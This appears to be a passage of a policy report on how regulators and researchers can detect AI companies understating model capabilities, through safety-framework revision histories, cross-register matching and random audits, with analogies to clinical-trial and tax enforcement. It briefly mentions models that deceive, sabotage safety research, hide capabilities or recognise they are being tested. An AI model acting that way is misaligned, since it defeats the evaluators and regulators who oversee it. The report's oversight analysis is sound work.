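Google DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment. The same version also added a level for harmful manipulation, so the changes did not all go in one direction. But a general statement about sharper definitions does not explain why the company removed a figure such as "2x". An outsider could have used the figure to argue that a model had crossed the threshold, but would now first have to establish what "substantially" means.

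xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of that August did not. In between, in July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final version also replaced several promises with "may", including one to have outside experts test its safeguards. In fairness, a draft is not a commitment, and companies publish drafts partly to find out what is wrong with them. But if xAI had good reasons for removing the thresholds, it would have cost little to give them.

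Stelling and colleagues did not accuse either company of gaming. They concluded that unless a company publishes a changelog and explains its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or weakened its commitments. A company might also simplify its public document while its internal rules stay the same or become stricter.

### Anthropic's rewrite in 2026

Stelling and colleagues contrast these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026, which removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. That is a larger retreat than any of the changes above, but Anthropic explained it at length.

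In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high either. Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and said that no company could put the safeguards for the higher levels in place alone. It could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model.

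The timing is again suggestive. On 10 February, Anthropic declared that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the framework in which that threshold carried heavy duties. A company that wanted to escape the rule would have reason to do this, but so would an honest one, because a rule's faults show up when a model approaches it.

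Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His account is the closest thing to direct testimony about the motive for strategic self-classification. It confirms that strict duties tempt a firm to declare "below", but it also gives an honest reason to loosen them.

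GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, accepts in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Four smaller revisions followed by July, two of which concerned the threshold for automated research. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Readers had thought that doubling researchers' productivity might be enough. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress, so the reading Anthropic chose is harder to meet. Version 3.4, on 8 July, added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

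Anthropic said that both changes reflected what it had always meant and that the threshold had been difficult to define, which is plausible. But the wording could soon determine whether the threshold has been met, because METR estimated in its October assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also leave the text unchanged and explain later what it meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first with a High rating for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed.

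The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with High cyber capability. These are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said that OpenAI had released the model without them, which would violate SB 53 as well as OpenAI's own promise.

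OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had already explained this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

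Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its April 2025 framework had placed long-range autonomy among the "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced tests. So on OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards applied depended on a capability that it could not yet measure well.

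According to Gallagher, OpenAI said in the safety report's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project's newsletter and is therefore not a neutral source.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over the model appears to have followed by early December 2026. This does not vindicate OpenAI, since an investigation may be under way in private. But no authority has said which reading is right, so the next company with a vague clause will not know which reading applies.

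In the earlier model's terms, OpenAI's reading could be an honest interpretation (b) or a convenient one (m). OpenAI declared the higher level, so it did not understate the rating. The dispute is about what that level required. OpenAI's position would be much stronger if it had published its reading before it had a model rated High to release.

Gallagher describes a similar problem at Google, whose framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves a model. On 12 February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been using the new model, which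 would be a misclassification, but the dates alone cannot prove which model it used.

xAI's case is simpler because its rule had a number. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. One score just under a limit is not bunching, but it is the sort of result for which a regulator should ask to see every test run.

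### Holding a model to the earlier text

These cases suggest that researchers could use public documents to check each model against the version of the safety framework in force when its training began, as they would check a trial against its protocol.

1. Save a dated copy of every version of the framework, including drafts and explanations in system cards.
2. Find the version in force when the model's training began.
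3. Apply that version to the model's published test results and safeguards.
4. Compare the outcome with what the company declared and did at release.

If the two outcomes match, later revisions made no difference to that model, however suspicious their timing. If they differ, the company should have to explain the change. Applied to four of the models above, the test gives mixed results:

| Model | Earlier text | What changed | Outcome under the earlier text |
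|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's policy before 14 May 2025 | The security standard excluded more insiders | Depends on whether Anthropic's security already covered them |
| Grok 4 | xAI's draft of February 2025 | xAI dropped the thresholds a month after release | Above the draft's cyber thresholds |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Nothing in the text; OpenAI explained its reading at release | Disputed |
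| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's version 2.2 | Anthropic rewrote the policy after its declaration | Same declaration |

The hardest step is finding the right version, because companies rarely publish the date training began. A regulator can ask for the date, and an outsider can apply every version that might have been in force to see whether the choice matters. For Opus 4, the choice doesn't affect the question about insiders, since all the earlier versions had the stricter rule. But it does affect whether Anthropic was still bound by its promise to publish its ASL-4 tests, because that promise lapsed on 31 March.

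A company may also set out its commitments in more than one document. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to cover its legal duties. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar role alongside its Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A researcher has to track both of a company's documents to notice if a promise moves from the binding one to the voluntary one.

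A criterion can still be open to interpretation after its text is fixed, as the GPT-5.3-Codex case shows. One solution is to accept a company's reading of an unclear clause only if the company published that reading before it had the model's results. Otherwise, the researcher would record the case as disputed rather than as a breach.

Companies learn from testing, and they shouldn't have to follow a bad rule just because it was in force when training began. The test doesn't require them to. A company can release the model under the new text, just as researchers can report a better outcome measure in a trial, as long as it shows what the old text would have required. If the new text is stricter, the company should follow it.

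### Counting the direction and timing of changes

A single revision before a launch proves little, so in the second half of the test researchers would look for a pattern across many. They would mark each change as looser, stricter or unclear, and note whether the company gave a reason and how soon a release followed. They have to do this clause by clause because one revision can loosen some requirements and tighten others. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, narrowed a threshold and reduced the number of employees who must receive the full risk reports, but it required the company to disclose when it redacts the public ones.

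Two people should mark the changes independently, preferably without knowing the company or the dates. Reviewers of clinical trials can do this reliably. Three reviewers reached an agreement score of 0.87 out of 1 in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a check of gastroenterology trials. Safety frameworks are vaguer than registry entries, so agreement would probably be lower.

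Suppose a company releases a major model every four months, and researchers look at the 30 days before each release. Those windows cover about a quarter of the year. If the company made five loosening changes at times unrelated to its releases, the chance that four or more would fall inside the windows is

5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 1.6%

That would be worth investigating. But if the company releases a model every two months, the windows cover half the year and the chance rises to 19%. Developers now release models so often that almost any revision comes shortly before a release. Researchers would do better to count only the releases that a change could have helped, such as releases of models close to the threshold.

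Revisions can also cluster before launches for an innocent reason, because staff reread the policy then and notice its faults. If that is the cause, changes that tighten the policy should cluster there too. This explanation is less plausible for a company that loosens its policy just before launches but tightens it at times spread over the year.

The count of loosened commitments is biased against companies that make precise promises. These companies will sometimes have to take a promise back, while a company that promises only to act "as appropriate" never has to revise anything. Anthropic has the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' study and also the longest public list of changes, which is partly why this section discusses it so much. Researchers should therefore divide the number of loosened commitments by the number of specific commitments the company had made, and report companies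 with hardly any specific commitments separately.

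## Missing and conflicting declarations across registers

A researcher can compare a firm's descriptions of the same model to two authorities, just as they can compare two versions of its safety framework. Matching the entries for one product in two registers may reveal incompatible answers. It can also reveal a missing declaration, when a product appears in one register but not in another where the law seems to require an entry.

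Clinical trials provide the best evidence on this method too. A trial's sponsor, meaning the company, university or agency responsible for it, often enters the trial in both an American and a European register.

### Trials entered in two registers

Fleminger and Goldacre (2018), in *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies*, checked whether ClinicalTrials.gov (the American register) and the EU Clinical Trials Register agreed in June 2017 on which trials had finished. Results are due only after a trial ends, so a finished trial still marked "ongoing" appears to have no results due.

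The pairs were hard to find. Each register has a field for the other's identification number, but sponsors often leave it blank. Among the pairs that Fleminger and Goldacre found, 67% of the American entries included the European number, but only 24% of the European entries included the American one. They found about a fifth of the pairs only because the titles were identical. They matched 11,988 trials in total, and they probably missed others whose titles differed slightly.

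They then sorted the registers' status labels into two categories, ongoing and completed. ClinicalTrials.gov has one status per trial. The EU register has a separate entry for each country and no overall status, so they treated a trial as ongoing if any country's entry was still open and the register held no results. They set aside 1,496 pairs that had no comparable status.

Of the remaining 10,492 trials, 16.2% had conflicting statuses. In nine out of ten conflicts, the trial was complete in the American register and ongoing in the European one. A third of the trials marked as ongoing in the European register were complete in the American one, compared with 5% the other way round.

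Either concealment or neglect would produce such a lopsided result. An entry stays "ongoing" until somebody changes it, and a trial in five countries needs five changes. If staff make each change 95% of the time, about 23% of finished five-country trials will still have at least one entry marked "ongoing". Fleminger and Goldacre thought that sponsors might give European entries lower priority, or that their updates might not reach the public register, but could not tell which.

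Errors that all favor the firm are normally a reason to suspect concealment, but these could also come from neglect, because the answer that suits the firm is also the one that remains when nobody updates the entry. A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether out-of-date entries are more common for trials with disappointing results, as we would expect from concealment. Fleminger and Goldacre did not test this.

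A smaller review, *Reliability of Trial Information Across Registries for Trials With Multiple Registrations*, shows that agreement between registers depends heavily on how a match is defined. Of 57 trials with comparable dates for the first patient's enrollment, only one had exactly the same date across registers. Allowing a difference of up to 30 days raised the number to 43. The registers also listed different primary outcomes for 13% of the review's 197 trials, which is harder to attribute to slow paperwork. If a researcher flagged every difference, those cases would be hard to find among dozens of trivial ones.

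### Results that never arrived

A researcher can find a conflict by comparing two entries, but has to know that an entry should exist before identifying it as missing.

A 2007 US law requires sponsors to submit the results of certain trials to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered, and early studies of compliance included some trials it did not cover. A regulation that took effect in 2017 settled most of the disagreement by tying coverage to specific fields in the register.

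In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre could therefore apply the criteria to the whole register. In September 2019 the register held 316,342 trials, of which 4,209 were due to report. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of these, and on time or late for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 trials without results.

According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations*, companies submitted 50% of their trial results on time, compared with 34% for other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government. Sponsors that ran many trials submitted 66% on time, and those with little experience submitted 21%. Government agencies have no share price to protect, so their low rate suggests that much of the failure to report on time came from weak administration.

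However, DeVito and colleagues found that once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it. Companies that usually report on time may have a particular reason for holding back the few results they don't report. But it may also be that the staff on those trials had left or the company had lost interest in the drug.

Many trial results are still missing. In March 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about them. The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the law were missing results, and its commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, notes that a widely used independent tracker shows only 21.5% of results missing.

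The tracker's conservative rules may explain part of this difference. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that ClinicalTrials.gov does not publish its record of which trials the law covers, so the tracker infers this from other fields. The tracker also allows an extra 30 days before it lists a trial as overdue, and it assumes the longest possible extension, two years, when a sponsor has a certificate of delay. Each of these choices makes the tracker less likely to flag compliant sponsors wrongly but more likely to miss late ones.

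Publicity has had little visible effect so far. UAEM, an advocacy group, used the tracker's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. The analysis had no comparison group, so some or all of that rise might have happened anyway. TranspariMED counts eight warning letters from the FDA and no fines.

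The American law is weakly enforced, but AI regulators could copy its rule holding sponsors to the dates they enter in the register. If a wrong date makes a trial look overdue, the sponsor is in breach until it corrects the entry, so it can't use carelessness as a defense.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The nearest AI precedent is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. It is if they rely on its output alone, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule human judgment. Two employers using identical software can therefore honestly reach opposite answers.

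For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After the research team checked the results and emailed the employers, its count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

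The researchers found nothing for about 95% of these employers, but they declined to conclude that those employers had broken the law because there were seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was not covered. It might still be looking for an auditor, have sent its notices by email or post, have put the documents somewhere hard to find, or have received the audit and decided not to publish it.

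Only some of these missing declarations are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they could count the employers that had complied but not the ones that had failed to. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City, which is legal and is a redesign of the kind discussed earlier.

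The published audits had suspiciously good results. Each audit compares how often a tool selects or favorably scores members of different groups, dividing each group's rate by that of the most favored group. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no limit. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold, and several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

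These employers had a reason to withhold bad audits. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, while a bad audit could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. If employers with bad results didn't publish them, the published audits would look good even if they were all accurate. The same could happen with AI developers' risk reports, so a researcher who compares only published declarations may be comparing the firms that had the least reason to withhold theirs.

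For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The city apparently kept no public collection, so the team searched careers pages and auditors' websites. Some companies posted each new audit at the old one's address, which erased the earlier version. The team had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

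In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

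The comparison is strong evidence that the city's review was inadequate, but it is less informative about employers. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. Neither review therefore tested employers that had published nothing. The problems concerned matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The figure of 17 also counts potential violations rather than companies, and the city did not commit to investigating them fully, so nobody knows how many would be confirmed.

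The city told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have had trouble finding it. The city relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

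### Matching the documents for one frontier model

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of an AI model's declarations across registers. Until recently there were few declarations to compare, since California's transparency reports began only in 2026 and the New York and Illinois disclosure statements start in 2027.

Suppose a fictional developer, Firm C, releases a model called M2 in March 2027. An outsider could collect four kinds of document:

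- the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, if it is public by then
- the summary of training content that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish, whatever the model's size
- Firm C's transparency report and safety framework under California law
- the lists of large frontier developers in New York and Illinois

Regulators would have more information. The Commission would hold any notice about M2's training compute, and the safety report that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to send. The states would hold confidential summaries of the risks from Firm C's internal models.

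The researcher should record the exact version of the model, its release date in each place, and the legal entity that made each declaration, along with that entity's owners. Without a shared identification number, the researcher has to use these details to match declarations across registers, as titles were used to match records of clinical trials. These details are less reliable than titles were, because a developer can update a model without changing its name.

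Some declarations should agree even though the laws differ. A model above California's compute threshold should also be above the EU's, which is a tenth as high. The jurisdictions may count training compute differently, but their totals would have to differ at least tenfold for a model to exceed only California's threshold. It is normal for a model to exceed only the EU's.

The table shows some mismatches that a researcher might find for Firm C. Only a regulator would normally see the last one.

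| Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm C calls M2 a frontier model in California, but M2 is not on the EU list | The Commission accepted that M2 poses no systemic risk, or has not updated the list | Ask for the list's date and whether Firm C sent a notice |
| M2 is on the EU list, but Firm C says it is not a frontier model in California | Different definitions: compute of 3 × 10^25 fits both answers | Look for an outside estimate well above 10^26 |
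| The California report is dated March, and the EU summary is dated May | Firm C released M2 later in Europe | Compare the launch announcements |
| New York lists C Holdings, and Illinois lists C Labs | A parent company filed in one state and its subsidiary in the other | Compare the owners named in the disclosure statements |
| The system card gives a cyber test score that the California report leaves out | Firm C redacted it for security, then published it after fixing the problem | Read the justification for the redaction and the dates |
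| A research article by Firm C describes a model, M3, that has no transparency report | Firm C uses M3 only internally | Ask the state agency whether its confidential summaries cover M3 |
| M2's biology score is 61% in the EU safety report and 54% in the California report | Firm C tested different versions, or counted refusals differently | Ask for the version numbers and the scoring rules |

Most of these would probably be harmless. The first deserves the quickest follow-up, because a difference in definitions cannot explain it, but Firm C may have overstated its status in California. *Null Compliance* describes firms that follow rules which may not apply to them, out of caution or for their reputation. It reports that one employer published a bias audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. A transparency report is therefore weaker evidence than an explicit statement that the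 model exceeds 10^26 operations.

The last mismatch could be the most revealing if innocent explanations are ruled out. If Firm C confirms that both scores come from the same test runs on the same version, scored by the same rules, the main innocent explanation left is a typing mistake. The regulator should therefore ask for the original records before drawing a conclusion.

Monitors will need to track corporate structure continuously. California's revenue threshold counts affiliates, so a small laboratory can count as a large frontier developer because of who owns it, and its status can change when someone buys it. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science faces a similar problem with its tracker of European trials. No authoritative source records which organizations have merged or split, so the team works out the relationships itself. Changes of jurisdiction can cause false alarms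 too. After Brexit, the EU register froze its entries for ongoing British trials, so those trials will always look unfinished there.

To find missing declarations, researchers could start with a list of developers that probably qualify. They could use trackers of large models, such as Epoch AI's, to identify firms that have probably trained one, and company accounts to see which earn more than $500 million. The list should be short enough to check by hand. If a firm on it appears in New York's register but not in Illinois's, the researcher can cite both public facts and ask the firm to explain the difference.

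Matching cannot catch a firm that appears in neither register. As with New York City's employers, the firm may have honestly judged that its models are too small, skewed the calculation, or not done one. States could fix much of this by requiring any developer with enough revenue and a sizeable model to declare which side of the compute threshold it is on and how it knows. The EU already does something similar with online platforms' user numbers.

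### The EU register of systems declared not high-risk

The AI Act requires a negative declaration in one case. A provider that claims its system is exempt from high-risk status, even though it has a listed use such as recruitment, must register the system in an EU database.

Under Annex VIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, an entry contains:

- the provider's name and contact details, and those of any representative
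- the system's trade name and its intended purpose
- the condition for exemption that the provider relies on
- a short summary of the reasons
- whether the system is still on the market, and in which EU countries

Researchers should check these fields against the amended Act before designing a test around them. Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a section the public cannot see, and the 2024 text doesn't require them to enter the condition or the reasons there.

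The register will not be much use until the high-risk duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027. Any entries before then will come from providers that chose to register early, which may be more careful than the rest. A sensible first comparison would use data from well into 2028, after the initial rush of entries. Researchers should save dated copies from the start, since *Auditing the Audits* showed that earlier versions can easily disappear.

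The simplest check compares a single register entry with the provider's website. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a narrow statement of purpose does not override the provider's marketing. A provider would fail this check if it registered a tool that "organizes incoming applications" as preparatory work while its website promised to show employers their best candidates first. Some entries may also contradict themselves, for example by claiming the exemption for software described as profiling applicants, since such software is always high-risk.

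An employer that publishes a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 is usually accepting that it relies heavily on the tool in its hiring decisions. If the vendor registers the same tool in the EU as merely preparatory, that is a reason to check how European customers use it. The mismatch may be innocent, since the New York employer might rely on the tool more than the vendor intended, or might have published the audit out of caution. But if dozens of employers rely on it heavily, the vendor will struggle to argue that it did not expect them to.

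For patterns across sectors and countries, the useful figure is the exemption share:

exemption share = systems declared exempt ÷ all systems registered for the same listed use

Providers register high-risk systems in the same database as exempt ones, so a researcher can calculate the share claimed as exempt without outside data. Suppose providers in one country claim the exemption for 60 of their 100 recruitment systems, and providers in another for 30 of 100. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap of 14 points or more only about one time in 20, so the 30-point gap here needs an explanation. With ten systems in each country, even a 40-point gap could be due to chance.

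The first thing to check is the mix of products, since one country's firms may mainly sell software that converts file formats and the other's software that scores applicants. If the gap remains among products with similar purposes, the next question is whether it comes from a few providers or a few law firms' standard wording. A country would merit closer inquiry if its exemption share rose after providers moved there from places with stricter authorities. A sector would too if nearly all providers in it relied on the "preparatory" condition, or if providers narrowed their stated purposes just before December 2027 without changing their products.

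Low numbers need the same care. *Trends and variation in data quality and availability on the European Union* compares the EU trial register with national regulators' counts. The French regulator received more than 800 trial applications a year in 2013 and 2014, but the register contained only 215 French entries for the two years combined. Anyone relying on the register alone would have concluded that France ran unusually few trials. Norway had a similar shortfall in earlier years, while the two counts roughly matched for Sweden and Denmark.

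An outside count would be just as important for AI systems, because the exemption share leaves out providers that registered nothing. A provider that decides its product has no listed use does not have to register it, even as exempt, which is more convenient than claiming the exemption. Researchers could list the recruitment tools that vendors advertise in each country, look up each one in the database, and ask first about those that are missing.

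## From a suspicious pattern to a finding

A vendor that appears in no register and a model that falls just below a threshold both deserve a closer look, but neither proves strategic self-classification. The strength of such evidence depends on how accurate the test is and how common strategic declarations are.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 10% of declarations are strategic. A test flags 70% of those, and also 10% of the honest ones, which are false alarms. For 1,000 declarations, the results would look like this:

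| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Only 70 of the 160 flagged declarations, about 44%, are strategic. A regulator that accused every flagged firm would be wrong more often than right, even though the test is seven times as likely to flag a strategic declaration as an honest one. Honest declarations are so much more common that the tenth of them the test wrongly flags outnumber the strategic ones it correctly flags.

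If twelve AI developers make one declaration each, the same test will produce an average of 0.8 correct flags and 1.1 false ones, and the flags alone don't show which are correct. Even if all twelve developers are honest, the test has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of them.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, meaning the share of all declarations that are strategic. The test flags a share s of the strategic declarations and a share f of the honest ones. With s at 70% and f at 10%, the answer depends heavily on the base rate:

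| Base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 2% | 13% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 88% |

A regulator could use a stricter test. If 10% of declarations were strategic, and the test flagged 40% of those and only 2% of honest ones, 69% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 60% of the strategic declarations, and with twelve developers it would flag nobody about half the time.

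A flag from a second, equally good test would raise the probability from 44% to 84% if the two tests' errors were unrelated. But one innocent cause, such as an unusually strict definition of a solved task, can trigger both tests.

Nobody knows the base rate of strategic AI declarations, and counting flags will not reveal it. The test above flags 16% of declarations when a tenth of them are strategic. If its false-alarm rate were 16%, it would flag the same share even if every firm were honest. Learning either the base rate or the false-alarm rate requires investigating declarations that do not look suspicious.

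### Random and targeted audits

Tax authorities have done this for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks some returns for audit at random and others by computerized screening, according to its *Compliance presence*. Random audits show how common misreporting is and what kinds of taxpayer do it. The IRS can then aim its other audits at returns with similar features.

Targeted audits alone would give a regulator a distorted picture of how common gaming is. In the example of 1,000 declarations, 44% of the flagged ones were strategic, so a regulator that investigated only those might think gaming was rampant. It would also never see the 30 strategic declarations that the test missed, so it could not learn from them how to improve the test.

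The main American programme of random tax audits is the National Research Program, which began in 2001. Accounting Today's *National research program provides tax gap measure* reports that the programme selected about 46,000 returns between 2001 and 2004, for the first study of taxpayer compliance since 1988. The IRS included more high-income returns than a simple random sample would have, so that it could draw conclusions about that group too.

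Oversampling works only if the researcher corrects for it. Suppose high earners file 5% of returns but make up 40% of the sample, and auditors find misreporting in 30% of their returns and 10% of everyone else's. The misreporting rate in the sample is 18%. Weighting each group by its share of all returns gives 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%. An AI regulator could audit more declarations close to a threshold, where gaming is most useful, and apply the same correction.

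Even a thorough audit misses things, so the IRS adjusts its random-audit results for misreporting that its examiners did not detect. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. Almost half of the final figure is therefore a statistical correction. An AI audit would need a similar allowance, because the auditor, like the developer, can miss a capability if elicitation is weak or the model recognizes that it is being tested.

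Audits also require experienced staff, and governments do not always keep them. Brookings' *Compliance and enforcement* reports that the IRS has lost more than 30% of its revenue agents, and that its enforcement revenue fell by nearly $5 billion from fiscal year 2024 to 2025, mainly because examinations brought in less.

### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, used random audits in Denmark to find out why people report honestly. They studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

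The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party also reported to the tax authority, such as wages reported by an employer. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so the overall evasion rate was modest.

This contrast is the best evidence that figures may look honest more because of people's circumstances than their character. The same population reported its wages almost perfectly but evaded tax on its other income. Some of the difference may arise because different people earn the two kinds of income, since a shopkeeper has more self-reported income than a nurse. But a past audit or a threatening letter had a significant effect on the income people reported themselves and no effect on income that third parties also reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

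Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates increased evasion, though the effect was small compared with legal avoidance and changes in behavior. In AI, too, a stricter threshold might lead more firms to redesign their products than to misreport them.

AI declarations are mostly self-reported. The closest equivalents to an employer's report of wages are a cloud provider's record of chip-hours and an independent test of the same model, and most declarations in this field have neither. If developers resemble Danish taxpayers, adding a second source of information for each declaration would help more than finding a better way to compare declarations with one another.

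### Random audits of a few dozen declarations

A regulator of AI developers can't draw a sample of 46,000. Suppose twelve developers each make four declarations a year, and the regulator audits 12 of the 48 at random. If five of the 48 are strategic, the audits will miss all five 22% of the time. Even if nine are strategic, the audits will miss them all 6% of the time. A year of clean audits is therefore consistent with quite a lot of gaming, much as a small sample left bunching tests with little power to detect a response.

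Results from several years can be combined if the rules stay roughly the same. Random audits can also deter gaming before they produce a good estimate, because every developer knows that its next declaration has a one-in-four chance of being inspected. The Danish letters had an effect even without an audit.

With so few firms, a regulator could also check every declaration lightly and choose at random which ones to audit deeply. The light check might involve requesting the test logs and scoring rules, while the deep audit would repeat the tests. The deep audits should focus on declarations of "below", because these save the developer money, but include a few of "above" to measure how often developers declare it out of caution or for publicity.

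### How firms adapt to a known test

Once firms know what pattern a regulator looks for, they can avoid producing it. Suppose a regulator flags any score up to three points below a threshold of 50. Firms whose models would really score 52 used to publish 48. They now publish 45, and the suspicious cluster just below the threshold disappears.

The larger understatement is easier to catch through outside measurement. Suppose an independent tester applies the firm's own scoring rules and has a typical error of three points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the tester's score would exceed an honest firm's declared score by at least four points about 9% of the time, but by at least seven only 1% of the time. A regulator that combines a bunching test with outside measurement therefore forces the firm to choose which check to risk failing.

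Firms can also copy one another. Suppose three developers have models that would score 46, 51 and 57, so that honest declarations would be "below", "above" and "above". The first developer publishes "below", and the other two adopt similar wording and similar scores. A researcher would then see no more spread between the firms than if the models really scored 46, 47 and 48. Uniform declarations therefore do not prove honesty, just as similar gaps between official and real emissions did not prove that the carmakers were honest.

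Too much agreement can even be a reason for suspicion. Legal experts who classified AI systems under the draft AI Act often disagreed, although they had nothing to gain. If each of twelve honest firms independently has a 70% chance of reading an unclear rule as "below", all twelve will do so only 1.4% of the time. This calculation assumes independence, but firms may use the same law firm, follow the same official guidance, or copy a competitor's reading because they honestly think it is right.

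A regulator can make copying harder by collecting declarations on the same day and publishing them together. If models are released months apart, it can ask each developer to confidentially file its scoring rules and its interpretation of the threshold before testing begins. It can also keep the details of its screening secret, although firms will learn something from whom it investigates. Random audits don't have this weakness because they follow no pattern that a firm could learn to avoid.

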